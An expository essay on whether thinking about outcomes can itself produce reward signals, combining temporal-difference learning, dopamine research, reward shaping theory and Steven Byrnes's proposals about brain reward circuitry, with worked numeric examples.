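# Whether Thinking About Outcomes Can Itself Produce Reward Signals in Brains and Learning Machines

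## Reward, value and prediction error: what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment. An animal or a computer program tries different actions, and those that lead to good outcomes become more likely the next time. Psychologists began studying it in animals in the late nineteenth century, and computer scientists later built algorithms on the same principle. In most accounts, the reward comes from an event in the world, such as getting food or winning a game. But people often feel pleasure, pride or dread from a thought alone, and some machines train on experience they have simulated. Researchers disagree about whether a thought can itself supply a reward that the brain learns from, or whether it only draws on earlier rewards.

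Suppose someone important to you makes a puzzling remark. An hour later you realise it was a compliment and feel a sudden pleasure, although nobody has said or done anything new. This example comes from *Social drives 1* (2025), an essay by Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms with a view to making future AI safe. Byrnes thinks the realisation immediately triggers a reward in the brain. The pleasure might instead reflect a better forecast of how that person will treat you, or the surprise of the forecast changing. Learning theory calls these three possibilities reward, value and prediction error.

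### Four quantities and two formulas

A reward function is the rule that determines when a reward signal goes out. In a program, it is usually a few lines of code. The game-playing system AlphaZero can receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and as Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), swapping the two numbers would produce a system that gets better at losing. In the brain, the rule evolved. Byrnes places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep regions that also regulate hunger and body temperature. These largely genetically specified circuits can be called "innate reward circuitry". He concedes that this account is controversial, and that much of the dispute depends on how broadly one defines reinforcement learning.

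The reward signal is the positive or negative internal signal that this function sends and that learning uses as ground truth. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain, but the cheese itself is not a reward in this sense. The definition matters because an internal signal could, in principle, also have an internal cause.

Value is a learned estimate of the reward that a situation, plan or thought will lead to. Walking to a shop for sweets can have high value even if the walk brings no reward. A prediction error is the difference between what the learner expected and what it received or now expects, and the learner uses it to correct its values. A reward signal and a positive prediction error can both strengthen whatever came before them, so they are often hard to tell apart in experiments. "Reward-like signal" is a neutral term for either.

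Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known simple rule for such corrections in 1972. Suppose a bell comes before food. Let V stand for how strongly the bell predicts food, R for the size of the reward that arrives, and α for a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each trial:

new V = V + α × (R − V)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. If α is 0.2 and the food is worth 1, the bell's value V starts at 0 and rises to 0.2 after the first trial. The next error is 0.8, so V rises to 0.36. The steps shrink as the prediction improves, and V levels off at 1. If the food then stops coming, V fades, which is called extinction. R is now 0, so the first error is −1 and V drops to 0.8, then to 0.64, and to about 0.11 after ten trials without food.

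The same rule explains blocking, a result that ruled out the older idea that animals learn about any cue that comes shortly before food. A rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns almost nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light. When two cues appear together, V in the formula is the sum of their values. The light alone has already brought the error to zero, so there is no error left from which the rat could learn about the sound. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, credit blocking with establishing prediction error as the main driver of learning.

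Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats a whole trial as a single lump, with no account of time inside it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed that limit in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning. Here the value of a moment is the sum of all the rewards the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. It follows that the value of the present moment ought to equal the reward arriving now plus the discounted value of the next moment. Any gap between the two is the temporal-difference error, δ:

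δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

If γ = 0.9 and a learner moves from a situation worth 0.5 to one worth 1.0, with no reward on the way, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, this error raises the value of the earlier situation from 0.5 to 0.54. So, on the standard theory, a learner can receive a positive teaching signal at a moment when no reward arrives, because its prospects have improved. The open questions are what enables a thought to produce such a signal and how long it can keep doing so.

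### What dopamine adds

The temporal-difference error resembles the activity of real neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger long associated with reward. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys' midbrains. In one task a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days, the light triggered the burst and the reward no longer did. When an expected drop of juice failed to arrive, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Each of these changes has a counterpart in the formula. Unexpected juice makes r large while V(now) is still low. The light suddenly raises V(next). Juice that the monkey fully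 expects is cancelled by V(now), and missing juice leaves only the negative term.

Later experiments repeated the finding across species and recording methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa rank it among the most replicated in neuroscience. In one experiment they describe, artificially stimulating dopamine neurons let rats learn about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it, which shows that the signal can cause learning. But the match was never complete. Only 55 to 80 percent of the neurons that Schultz and colleagues recorded behaved this way. In the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum that receives dopamine, the dopamine level also rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and researchers still argue about why. Costa, Shimbo, Stalnaker and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*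 that dopamine matters even for learning about events that carry no reward. Dopamine is therefore ambiguous evidence about thoughts. Even on the classic account, a burst that accompanies a thought corresponds to δ, which can be positive because r is positive or because V(next) has risen, and a recording of the burst cannot distinguish the two.

### Wanting, liking and learning

The pleasantness of a thought is also a poor guide to whether it produces a reward signal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they showed the same facial expressions of liking as healthy rats, and after being trained to dislike the taste, they gaped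 in disgust. They could still like things and learn to dislike them, but they did not want anything. The review *Dopamine in the Brain* reports that mice engineered to lack dopamine learned where to find food in a maze if they first received caffeine, although this learning showed only on a later day, when a drug had restored their dopamine. So although dopamine bursts can cause learning, some learning happens without dopamine.

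Wanting can also occur without liking. Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users kept pressing a button that delivered a very low dose, while insisting that they felt nothing and that both of the buttons they could press gave only a placebo. They add that vivid drug-related imagery can trigger wanting in people. Such a craving is evidence of motivation, but it doesn't show whether the image produced a reward signal or recalled a value learned from past drug use. The pleasure that follows a compliment is equally indirect evidence, since a pleasant feeling may accompany a reward signal without being one.

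### Imagining and believing

The compliment is also weak as a test case because it contains news. When you work out what the remark meant, you learn that this person thinks well of you and may help you or seek you out. This updates your beliefs about the world, and good news raises expectations under every theory of learning discussed here. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice chose between two options while a hidden state of the task switched at random. Models in which a mouse keeps revising a probability for the hidden state matched both its choices and its dopamine release better than models without such beliefs. Dopamine release can therefore change when an animal draws an inference about its situation, and explaining this doesn't require a new kind of reward.

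Imagining, by contrast, means picturing an event without coming to believe that it has happened or will happen, as when you picture winning a lottery you never entered. If imagining alone produces a signal that drives learning, good news cannot be the explanation. Experiments in which people only imagine meeting someone therefore bear more closely on the question than experiments in which they receive real news.

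People can imagine feelings as well as events, and they can confuse an imagined feeling with a real one. Byrnes distinguishes the two in the introduction to his *Valence series*. Someone who pictures an insult and says they would be incredibly angry is usually only mildly angry at that moment, with a heart rate slightly above normal. The intense anger is part of the imagined scene. Byrnes allows that it can contribute to the real feeling, which is partly why people confuse them. Only the real feeling counts here, because a thought is rewarding if a reward signal occurs in the thinker's brain, however weak. Picturing oneself delighted does not establish that such a signal has occurred.

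### Three answers and a test

There are three main answers to the question of what a thought about a good outcome can teach.

- (a) Thoughts produce only prediction errors, which borrow their force from rewards the learner received earlier. The compliment feels good because approval has led to good things before.
- (b) Imagined experience teaches much as real experience does. The learner runs a world model, meaning a learned model that predicts what will happen next, and applies its ordinary updates to the simulated events, including any rewards the model predicts.
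- (c) Thoughts can trigger reward signals themselves. Byrnes defends this answer, and he attributes the effect to upstream generalisation, that is, learning in the inputs to the innate reward circuitry.

Learning from a world model is compatible with either of the other answers, because it concerns how far simulated practice can replace real experience. Borrowed value and triggered reward conflict with each other, but they can produce the same prediction error on any single occasion. Suppose the realisation about the compliment raises value from 0.5 to 1.0 and triggers no reward signal. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0.4, as in the earlier example. If value instead stays at 0.5 and the realisation triggers a reward signal of 0.45, the error is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5, which is also 0.4.

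Repetition can distinguish a thought whose value is borrowed from one that itself triggers a reward signal. Suppose the thought keeps recurring with nothing rewarding after it. If its value is borrowed, each recurrence is like the bell without the food, and the value fades. If the thought itself triggers a reward signal of, say, 0.5 each time, its value settles near 0.5 and stays there. Byrnes uses the same logic when he argues that a learned desire lasts only as long as it captures a lasting pattern in the reward function. Someone who tries an activity they expected to like, and finds it wholly miserable and embarrassing, may try it once more but probably not ten more times.

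In this test, a fading dopamine burst would not be enough to refute triggered reward. A reward that reliably follows a thought becomes expected, and expected rewards stop producing bursts, as the juice did in the monkeys. The better measure is whether the thought keeps its value, which shows in whether people keep returning to it or choosing what it favours. Real rewards can also interfere, because someone who daydreams about praise sometimes receives it, and that can restore a borrowed value. A world model can restore it too for as long as it predicts the reward, so the model must also learn that the reward does not come.

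According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use can leave the dopamine system oversensitive for months or years after a person stops, so cues and contexts still trigger bursts of wanting. A craving that lasts for years after drug use ends can therefore be mistaken for evidence that thinking about the drug produces a reward signal, when it may come only from the changed dopamine system.

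## What anticipation alone can teach under standard reinforcement learning

If thoughts get their value only from earlier rewards, the temporal-difference formula already determines what a learner can learn from them and for how long. A state in the formula can include what the learner is thinking, so "sitting in a chair" and "sitting in the same chair picturing cake" can count as two states. A thought is then a move from one to the other.

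Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, turned this idea into a formal model. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a learning task, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the rules that link them. To this they add thought states and thought actions. A thought action changes only the thought state. The outside world stays as it was, and the reward is exactly zero, so the prediction error for a thought is

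δ = γ × V(after the thought) − V(before the thought)

This error is positive whenever the thought raises expected value by enough to outweigh one step of discounting. With γ at 0.9, moving to a thought worth 0.5 gives an error of +0.05 from a state worth 0.4, and −0.03 from a state worth 0.48.

Such errors can teach a learner to think. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent stands in a corridor of ten squares with a reward at the right-hand end. It has two thought states. In one, its policy (its rule for choosing actions) moves it away from the reward, and in the other, towards it. After one round of learning, the agent first switches to the useful thought state, then walks to the reward. After ten rounds, it walks right from either thought state and no longer switches. Hanna and Corrado prove that a fully trained agent never thinks, because each thought delays the reward by a step and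 so multiplies its value by γ. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they could be, an agent might benefit from thinking just because it delays a penalty. At γ = 0.9, for example, five thoughts reduce a penalty of 1 to 0.59.

In this model, a thought is useful only if it leads to a better action that earns a real reward. Daydreams about good outcomes often lead to neither a better action nor a real reward.

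### A loop with no reward in it

Suppose someone alternates between sitting idly, which has a value of 0, and imagining cake, which has a value of 0.8 because of cakes eaten in the past. No cake arrives. With γ at 0.9, the two prediction errors are:

entering the thought: 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = +0.72

leaving the thought: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80

The loss comes one step after the gain, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 × −0.80 = −0.72. The two cancel.

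That calculation holds the values fixed. If the learner also updates them, with a learning rate of 0.5, entering the thought raises the value of sitting from 0 to 0.36. Leaving the thought then produces a smaller loss, because the learner returns to sitting, which now has a positive value. The table shows how the loop continues.

| Loop | Error on entering | Error on leaving | Value of sitting | Value of imagining |
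|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0.800 |
| 1 | +0.720 | −0.476 | 0.360 | 0.562 |
| 2 | +0.146 | −0.172 | 0.433 | 0.476 |
| 3 | −0.005 | −0.088 | 0.431 | 0.432 |
| 5 | −0.049 | −0.054 | 0.385 | 0.373 |
| 10 | −0.038 | −0.037 | 0.276 | 0.267 |
| 50 | −0.003 | −0.003 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

For two loops, the thought acts much like a reward. It produces positive errors, and sitting gains value only because it leads to the thought. On the third loop, the error on entering turns negative. After a few more loops, both values shrink toward zero by about 6.5 percent per loop. A lower learning rate would slow the process, but the values would still approach zero.

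### Why the errors cancel

The cancellation doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Take any two steps without reward, from state 0 to state 1 to state 2, and add the errors with the later one discounted:

[γV(1) − V(0)] + γ[γV(2) − V(1)] = γ²V(2) − V(0)

The value of the middle state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. Over a path of T steps, all the values cancel except those at the two ends, leaving γᵀV(end) − V(start). Mathematicians call this telescoping. If the path returns to where it began, the sum is (γᵀ − 1) × V(start), which is zero when the starting value is zero and slightly negative when it is positive. Starting the cake loop from the thought gives −0.80 + 0.9 × 0.72 = −0.152. Real rewards don't cancel this way, and neither would a reward signal that the thought itself triggered.

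The identity is exact only while the values stay fixed. In the table's first loop, the discounted sum is about +0.29 because the value of sitting rose before the learner returned to it. The sum is negative in every later loop.

Engineers met the same formula when they tried to speed up learning with extra rewards, a technique known as reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered bonuses built from a "potential" Φ, which is any number attached to each state, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. For each move the learner receives

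F = γ × Φ(next) − Φ(now)

They proved that adding such bonuses never changes which policy is best, whatever potential is used. They also showed that other kinds of bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

Other bonuses can teach a learning program the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen explains this with a simplified version in which every move has a reward of −1 and each move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back therefore give a net reward of 1, which the program can collect again and again. If each backward move also subtracts 3, the round trip gives −2,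 so repeating it lowers the total reward.

If the potential equals the learner's own values, F is the prediction error of a step without reward, and r + F is the prediction error, δ, of a step with reward. So even if a brain counted every rise and fall in its expectations as real reward, on top of the food or praise itself, the same behaviour would remain best. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this result assumes a potential that doesn't change over time. Learned values do change, and in the cake loop these changes bring the values down to zero.

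Anticipation can still affect how fast a learner improves. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, shows that a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its values, provided both have the same experiences. A shaping bonus therefore amounts to initial expectations, which later experience can correct. In tasks with a single distant goal, if a learner starts out too pessimistic, the time it needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the task. If it starts out optimistic and actions have predictable results, the time grows only polynomially.

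Recent experiments show that expectations need to be accurate to help. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid blocked by a line of lava with a single gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable route made learning faster. One based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable benefit over no bonus and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. By analogy, a hopeful thought could speed up learning if it is realistic, but a misleading one could do harm before experience corrects it.

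### Cues that reward behaviour for a time

Anticipation can temporarily reinforce behavior, an effect psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. *On the origin of the reward function* describes the standard experiment. Rats first see a visual cue followed by food. They then get a lever that produces only the cue, and they press it repeatedly even though no food comes.

*On the origin of the reward function* calls it premature to conclude that the cue has become a reward in its own right, and the cake loop shows why. A cue with learned value produces a positive error when it appears, which is enough to strengthen the lever press that preceded it. But each press also presents the cue without food, so the cue's learned value extinguishes and pressing should eventually stop.

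Borrowed value can pass along a chain. Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate to a metronome because food followed it. His assistant then showed the dog a black square just before the metronome sounded, without food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. In simulations of temporal-difference learning, the value of a cue in the square's position rises, then falls as the cue it predicts loses value. The value of sitting follows the same pattern in the cake loop, peaking at 0.433 on the second loop.

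The order of learning also matters. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats learned that cue A preceded cue B and that cue B preceded sugar pellets. Some rats learned about the sugar first, so B already had value when A began to precede it, and these rats later pressed a lever to obtain A. Other rats learned the link between A and B first, when B had no value yet. They had all the information needed to infer that A leads to sugar, but A did not reinforce their lever pressing. The formula predicts this, because if V(B) is 0 when A precedes B, there is no error and A gains no value. The result also suggests that being able to infer that something leads to a reward is not always enough to make it reinforcing.

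### When the effect lasts

Money is a conditioned reinforcer that keeps its power for a lifetime because people go on exchanging it for things they want. Occasional real rewards can maintain a thought's value in the same way. If on average one in ten cake daydreams ends with real cake, worth 1, the value of imagining fluctuates around 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.53, instead of falling to zero. Cake after roughly every seventh daydream would keep it near its original 0.8. Someone who tends to daydream shortly before dessert would show the same pattern, even if the daydreams don't cause the cake.

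Hanna and Corrado observed thoughts that lasted because real reward kept following them. They first trained an agent to walk to one corner of a grid after producing the symbol "A" and to the opposite corner after producing "B", though the symbols had no effect on the grid. They then rewarded the agent only for visiting both corners in order, so the symbols themselves earned nothing. Early on, about 30 percent of the agent's moves were symbols. The share fell to about 15 percent and stayed there, roughly two symbols in each successful run.

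A thought can also keep its value if the learner doesn't update values while thinking. Skipping an update can be sensible. If a friend phones while someone is doing a sum, the pleasure of hearing the friend's voice is no evidence that the last step was right, so a sensible learner wouldn't update on it. In the cake loop, with updating switched off, entering the thought produces +0.72 every time.

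The result depends on which parts of the learner have stopped learning. Many algorithms estimate values in one component and use the prediction errors to train another, which chooses actions. If only the value estimates freeze, the component that chooses actions continues to learn. Entering the thought produces a prediction error of +0.72. Each further step in the thought produces an error of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08, but leaving produces −0.80, so the learner comes to enter the thought and stay there. Over an endless daydream, the discounted errors from staying add up to −0.72 and exactly cancel the initial +0.72, but the learner stays anyway because it is trained on one error at a time.

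Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that the brain pauses some of its learning in this way. On his account, a learned detector of other people updates only when the senses pick up an actual person, but it still responds to thoughts about people. He thinks this is why people don't unlearn compassion while they are alone. The detector feeds the reward circuitry and doesn't store value itself, but pausing updates would also protect ordinary values from extinction.

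A learner could also register rises in value but not falls. If the cake learner ignored all negative errors, imagining would wrongly keep its value of 0.8 for ever, and the value of sitting would climb to 0.72 and stay there, which is also wrong. If each rise also counted as a reward and no fall counted against it, repeating the loop for ever would be worth 0.72 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or about 3.8, nearly five times the value that imagining cake started with.

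Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a bonus of this kind, which rewarded agents for getting closer to the goal and subtracted nothing when they moved back. They calculated that an agent could collect a discounted total of about 2.0 by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, but at most 1 by reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs. In the cake loop, though, the asymmetry has a permanent effect only if the learner learns nothing from falls. If it learns from falls more slowly than from rises, it still ends at zero but takes longer to get there.

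Animals may weigh good news more heavily than bad. In observing-response tasks, an animal can act to get a signal showing whether food is coming, but the action doesn't affect the food. Ignoring discounting, if food comes half the time, a good signal raises expected value from 0.5 to 1 and a bad one lowers it from 0.5 to 0. These prediction errors average zero, so a learner that registers both equally has no reason to seek the signal. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* discusses the proposal that the good signal reinforces the response because the animal associates it with food. By the same reasoning, though, the bad signal should discourage the response. The bad signal may count for less, or information may be rewarding in itself, and these tasks alone don't show which explanation is right. Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons fired less when expected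 juice failed to arrive, so the neurons do register some drops in expected value. This doesn't show whether they respond the same way when a pleasant daydream ends.

### From algorithm to brain

All these results depend on particular update rules, and small changes to those rules can alter them. Without discounting, the two values in the cake loop converge to about 0.53 instead of decaying to zero. Imagining cake then has no advantage over sitting, so the learner has no incentive to return to the thought, even though the thought keeps its value. The shaping theorem avoids such cases by requiring every undiscounted task to reach an end state, as Klassen's summary makes explicit. A stream of thought has no obvious end state.

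A learner's choices may not reveal its rule either. Wiewiora's two learners, one with bonuses and one with higher starting values, choose each action with the same probability after the same experiences, as long as their choices depend only on differences between the values of the available actions. An observer who saw only their behaviour couldn't tell which one was receiving a reward for anticipation.

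If a thought keeps its value for years without reward, the theory rules out borrowed value with ordinary discounting and updating. The brain may not be updating values during the thought, it may be missing the drops in value, or the thought may be triggering its own reward signal. We cannot determine which explanation is right from mathematics, because mathematics cannot show which algorithm a brain runs.

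## How learning before the reward circuitry could make a thought rewarding

For a thought to keep its value without help from outside, something in the brain has to send a reward signal when the thought occurs. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but they can't build one that responds to the thought "my boss was praising me", because each brain forms its own concepts from experience and the genome can't specify which neurons will represent them. Byrnes, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), calls this the symbol grounding problem. He proposes that the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany its innate reactions, then feeds that knowledge back into the circuits that produce the reactions.

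### A detector, a predictor and a loop

Byrnes thinks the brainstem has an innate detector, probably in or near a visual area called the superior colliculus, that responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, such as something skittering across the field of view. The detector evolved because some spiders are dangerous, but a centipede also sets it off, and a venomous spider that sits still may not. When the detector fires, the body becomes aroused, the eyes turn towards the animal, and the innate reward circuitry sends a negative reward signal.

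Next comes what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor, a small learning circuit that forecasts one innate reaction a fraction of a second ahead. Its input is whatever is active in the cortex at that moment, including sights, concepts and plans. Its output is a single number, p, the forecast. A third connection, the supervisor, carries the reaction that actually occurs, s, and the predictor corrects itself by the same kind of rule as Rescorla and Wagner's:

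new p = p + α × (s − p)

After a few frightening encounters, the predictor responds to webs, the word "spider" and the thought of a particular corner of the basement. Byrnes believes the brain has dozens to hundreds of these predictors, mostly in the amygdala (a region involved in fear and other emotional learning) and in nearby parts of the striatum and septum. One might predict goosebumps and another the release of cortisol, a stress hormone.

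The forecast can cause the reaction it predicts because the predictor's output feeds back into the innate circuit. If that circuit has direct evidence about the situation, it sets the reaction regardless of the forecast, which Byrnes calls override mode. If it has none, it produces the forecast reaction, which he calls defer-to-predictor mode. For example, as you sit down to lunch, a predictor forecasts that you will need digestive enzymes, and the body starts making them before the first bite. The innate circuit overrides the forecast and increases production if food arrives and enzymes are running short, or stops production if the body has been making them for a long time and no food has come.

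Byrnes also applies this loop to value. One predictor forecasts how good the current thought or plan will turn out to be, and in defer-to-predictor mode its output works much like value in temporal-difference learning. This predictor alone gives a thought only value borrowed from the outcome it forecasts. He adds that other predictors, such as those for fear or for the presence of another person, feed the circuits that calculate reward. Laughter is one of his examples. He thinks an innate circuit produces laughter and a positive reward signal when it receives a certain combination of signals for arousal and calm. Memories can supply those signals through the predictors, so a person lying alone in bed can think of something funny, laugh and receive a real reward.

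In upstream generalisation, what the brain has learned changes the inputs to the reward function, so a thought can set off a reward signal. Downstream generalisation spreads learned value to similar situations, but the reward function still produces a signal only when the original trigger occurs.

### The spider that is out of sight

*Social drives 1* explains why evolution might have favoured learning before the reward circuitry. Suppose seeing a large spider triggers a reward signal of −1, and you then close your eyes. The spider detector stops firing, although the spider is still just as dangerous.

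With downstream generalisation alone, having your eyes closed near a spider might start with a value of −0.8, because the situation resembles seeing one. But no negative reward signal follows, so the error is 0 − (−0.8) = +0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value moves to −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1 on successive occasions, and you would learn that closing your eyes solves the problem.

With upstream generalisation, the thought that a spider is nearby activates the fear predictor. The innate circuit receives no contrary signal, so it produces the predicted reaction and a negative reward signal of, say, −0.6. The value of closing your eyes then settles near −0.6, and you still have a reason to leave the room.

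Ordinary value learning would do somewhat better than this example suggests, because hidden spiders come back into view. If that happens one time in five, and nothing bad happens otherwise, closing your eyes has a value of 0.9 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.18. Leaving the room has a value of 0, so a learner that tried both would come to prefer leaving. But the −0.18 reflects only how often spiders reappear, not the risk of a bite. An individual may have no chance to learn from a bite, whereas natural selection can act on many generations of bites. Upstream generalisation could therefore plausibly be useful here, though that doesn't mean it evolved.

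Upstream generalisation also lets people escape an unpleasant feeling by thinking about something else. Byrnes discusses the example of a suffering friend, whose distress is unpleasant both to see and to think about. The discomfort therefore continues after you look away, until you turn your attention to another subject. He thinks anxiety partly prevents this escape by drawing attention back.

Another of his examples bears more directly on whether the mechanism exists. Someone sitting on a sealed, opaque box with a giant spider inside may be certain that it can't get out and still feel anxious. If the anxiety came only from what the person expects to happen, that certainty should remove it. A fear predictor that responds to the thought of a spider, whatever the person believes about the box, would explain why the anxiety remains. But so would a slow-learning value estimate that doesn't take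 the box into account, so the example shows only that people can feel anxious about a danger they believe can't reach them.

### A loop with a reward in it

The cake loop shows how much a reward from the thought itself would change. Everything stays as it was, except that the thought now triggers a reward signal of 0.3 each time. The signal comes while the person is imagining, so it counts towards the error on leaving the thought:

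0.3 + 0.9 × V(sitting) − V(imagining)

The values stop changing when both errors reach zero. That requires V(sitting) = 0.9 × V(imagining) and V(imagining) = 0.3 + 0.9 × V(sitting). Substituting one into the other gives

V(imagining) = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.58

V(sitting) = 0.9 × 1.58 ≈ 1.42

These final values don't depend on the starting ones. Someone who began with no liking for cake would end up with the same values, provided the thought triggered the same reward.

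The table compares this case with one where the predictor learns from the missing cake and loses a tenth of its output on every loop.

| Loop | Sitting (reward stays at 0.3) | Imagining (reward stays at 0.3) | Fading reward | Sitting (reward fades) | Imagining (reward fades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.800 | | 0 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.712 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.691 | 0.874 | 0.197 | 0.649 | 0.769 |
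| 10 | 0.899 | 1.074 | 0.116 | 0.688 | 0.748 |
| 20 | 1.154 | 1.321 | 0.041 | 0.524 | 0.536 |
| 50 | 1.385 | 1.544 | 0.002 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 1.420 | 1.578 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

If the predictor unlearns, the reward signal disappears and the values eventually fall to zero, though they last longer than in the original loop. Upstream generalisation therefore moves the problem of extinction from the value estimates to the predictor, and the hypothesis depends on the predictor not learning that the cake never comes.

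### Why the predictor might not unlearn

Part of Byrnes's answer is that in defer-to-predictor mode, the predictor's output determines its own supervisory signal. If it predicts a reaction of 0.6, the innate circuit produces a reaction of 0.6, and the supervisory signal is also 0.6. The error is zero, so the predictor can keep triggering the reaction at the same strength as long as the thought stays the same.

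But Byrnes notes that when thoughts change, each new output becomes the training target for the one just before it. Suppose the fear forecast is 0.8 for thinking about a spider and 0 for thinking about lunch, and a person alternates between the two, starting with lunch. With a learning rate of 0.5, the forecast for lunch rises to 0.4, the forecast for the spider falls to 0.6, and both approach 0.53. If the innate circuit then resets fear to zero whenever the person thinks about lunch, the spider forecast halves on every round and soon approaches zero. Self-supervision therefore preserves a thought's forecast only while the thought lasts, so it can't by itself keep a recurring daydream rewarding.

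A reader of Byrnes's proposal pointed out another weakness of self-supervision. A forecast that oscillated in time with the loop's delay would also match itself perfectly, so zero error doesn't guarantee a steady output. Byrnes agreed that the error would be zero but doubted that such oscillations would arise, partly because bodily reactions such as goosebumps can't switch on and off several times a second. He has reasoned through the circuit in his head but has not simulated it.

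The other part of his answer is that a predictor keeps responding during imagination but doesn't update, as described earlier. Suppose you are daydreaming about the singer Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the predictor learned from whatever you were thinking, it would come to associate the singer with fear. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the spider first forces attention onto itself, and the predictor learns only while attention is on what the eyes see. With learning paused during imagination, the reward in the cake loop would stay at 0.3, and the values would stay high.

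The argument depends mostly on this second assumption, which Byrnes supports mainly by arguing that it would be good design. He lists several ways the brain might do it, including blocking the error signal or using the chemical messenger acetylcholine to control the learning rate, and says he doesn't know which is right. A complete pause in learning is hard to reconcile with imaginal exposure, an established treatment in which patients repeatedly picture a feared event until the fear subsides. If no learning happened during imagination, picturing the event should not weaken the fear. The patients may be learning something else, such as that they can tolerate the memory, but the treatment at least suggests that some learning continues.

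Byrnes allows that learning during imagination might be almost zero instead of exactly zero, and even a small amount would add up over a lifetime. If the predictor's output fell by a thousandth each time a thought went unconfirmed, it would halve after about 700 repetitions.

Real-life exposure to something feared suggests how quickly a predictor might unlearn when learning is on. The psychiatrist David Burns recalls standing terrified on top of a 12-foot ladder as a schoolboy with a fear of heights. After about 15 minutes the fear suddenly disappeared, and afterwards he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes's interpretation is that the fear predictor kept confirming itself until an innate circuit overrode it and so retrained it. The abrupt ending fits this interpretation better than gradual extinction, but it is a single anecdote, recalled years later. The interpretation also makes it harder to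 explain how thoughts could stay rewarding. If an innate circuit can cut off fear or enzyme production when nothing happens for long enough, another might cut off the pleasure of a daydream, which would retrain the predictor unless learning was off at the time.

A predictor might also learn only weakly from false alarms. In a discussion below his essay *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes imagines a flash in the corner of the eye that has a 2 percent chance of preceding a punch in the stomach. Tensing the stomach takes little effort and a punch can do serious harm, so it makes sense to tense up every time, and a good learning rule would weaken the reaction only slightly after each false alarm. This could keep a protective reaction going for a long time, although it would still fade if no punch ever came. The argument is weaker for pleasant thoughts, because missing a pleasure rarely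 does as much harm as missing a danger.

### Imagined approval

Byrnes thinks the most common rewarding thought is that someone approves of us. He proposes an innate circuit that responds when another person seems pleased while we are paying attention to them. The other person is usually thinking about us at such moments, for instance when they make eye contact, so we learn to want their approval in particular. The reward is larger when the person seems important. Predictors then let the circuit respond when nobody is there.

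In *Reward Function Design* (2025), a collection of his ideas about reward functions, Byrnes calls the reward from imagined approval "a faint echo" of the reward from actual approval. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when putting on a pair at home, because they briefly picture their friends' reaction. Byrnes suggests that some people may do this 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds while awake, often without noticing. The number is a guess, but it is useful for testing the theories.

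If pride were only borrowed value, each of those moments would be a trial without reward. In the cake loop without a thought-triggered reward, even a learning rate of 0.001 would halve the values in about 7,000 rounds, which is less than a day at Byrnes's rate. Real approval could restore some of the value. Ten instances a day, each worth 1, would make up a thousandth of the total and hold the value of imagining approval at about 0.001 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), or 0.005. That could also count as a faint echo, so the weakness of the feeling doesn't favour either explanation.

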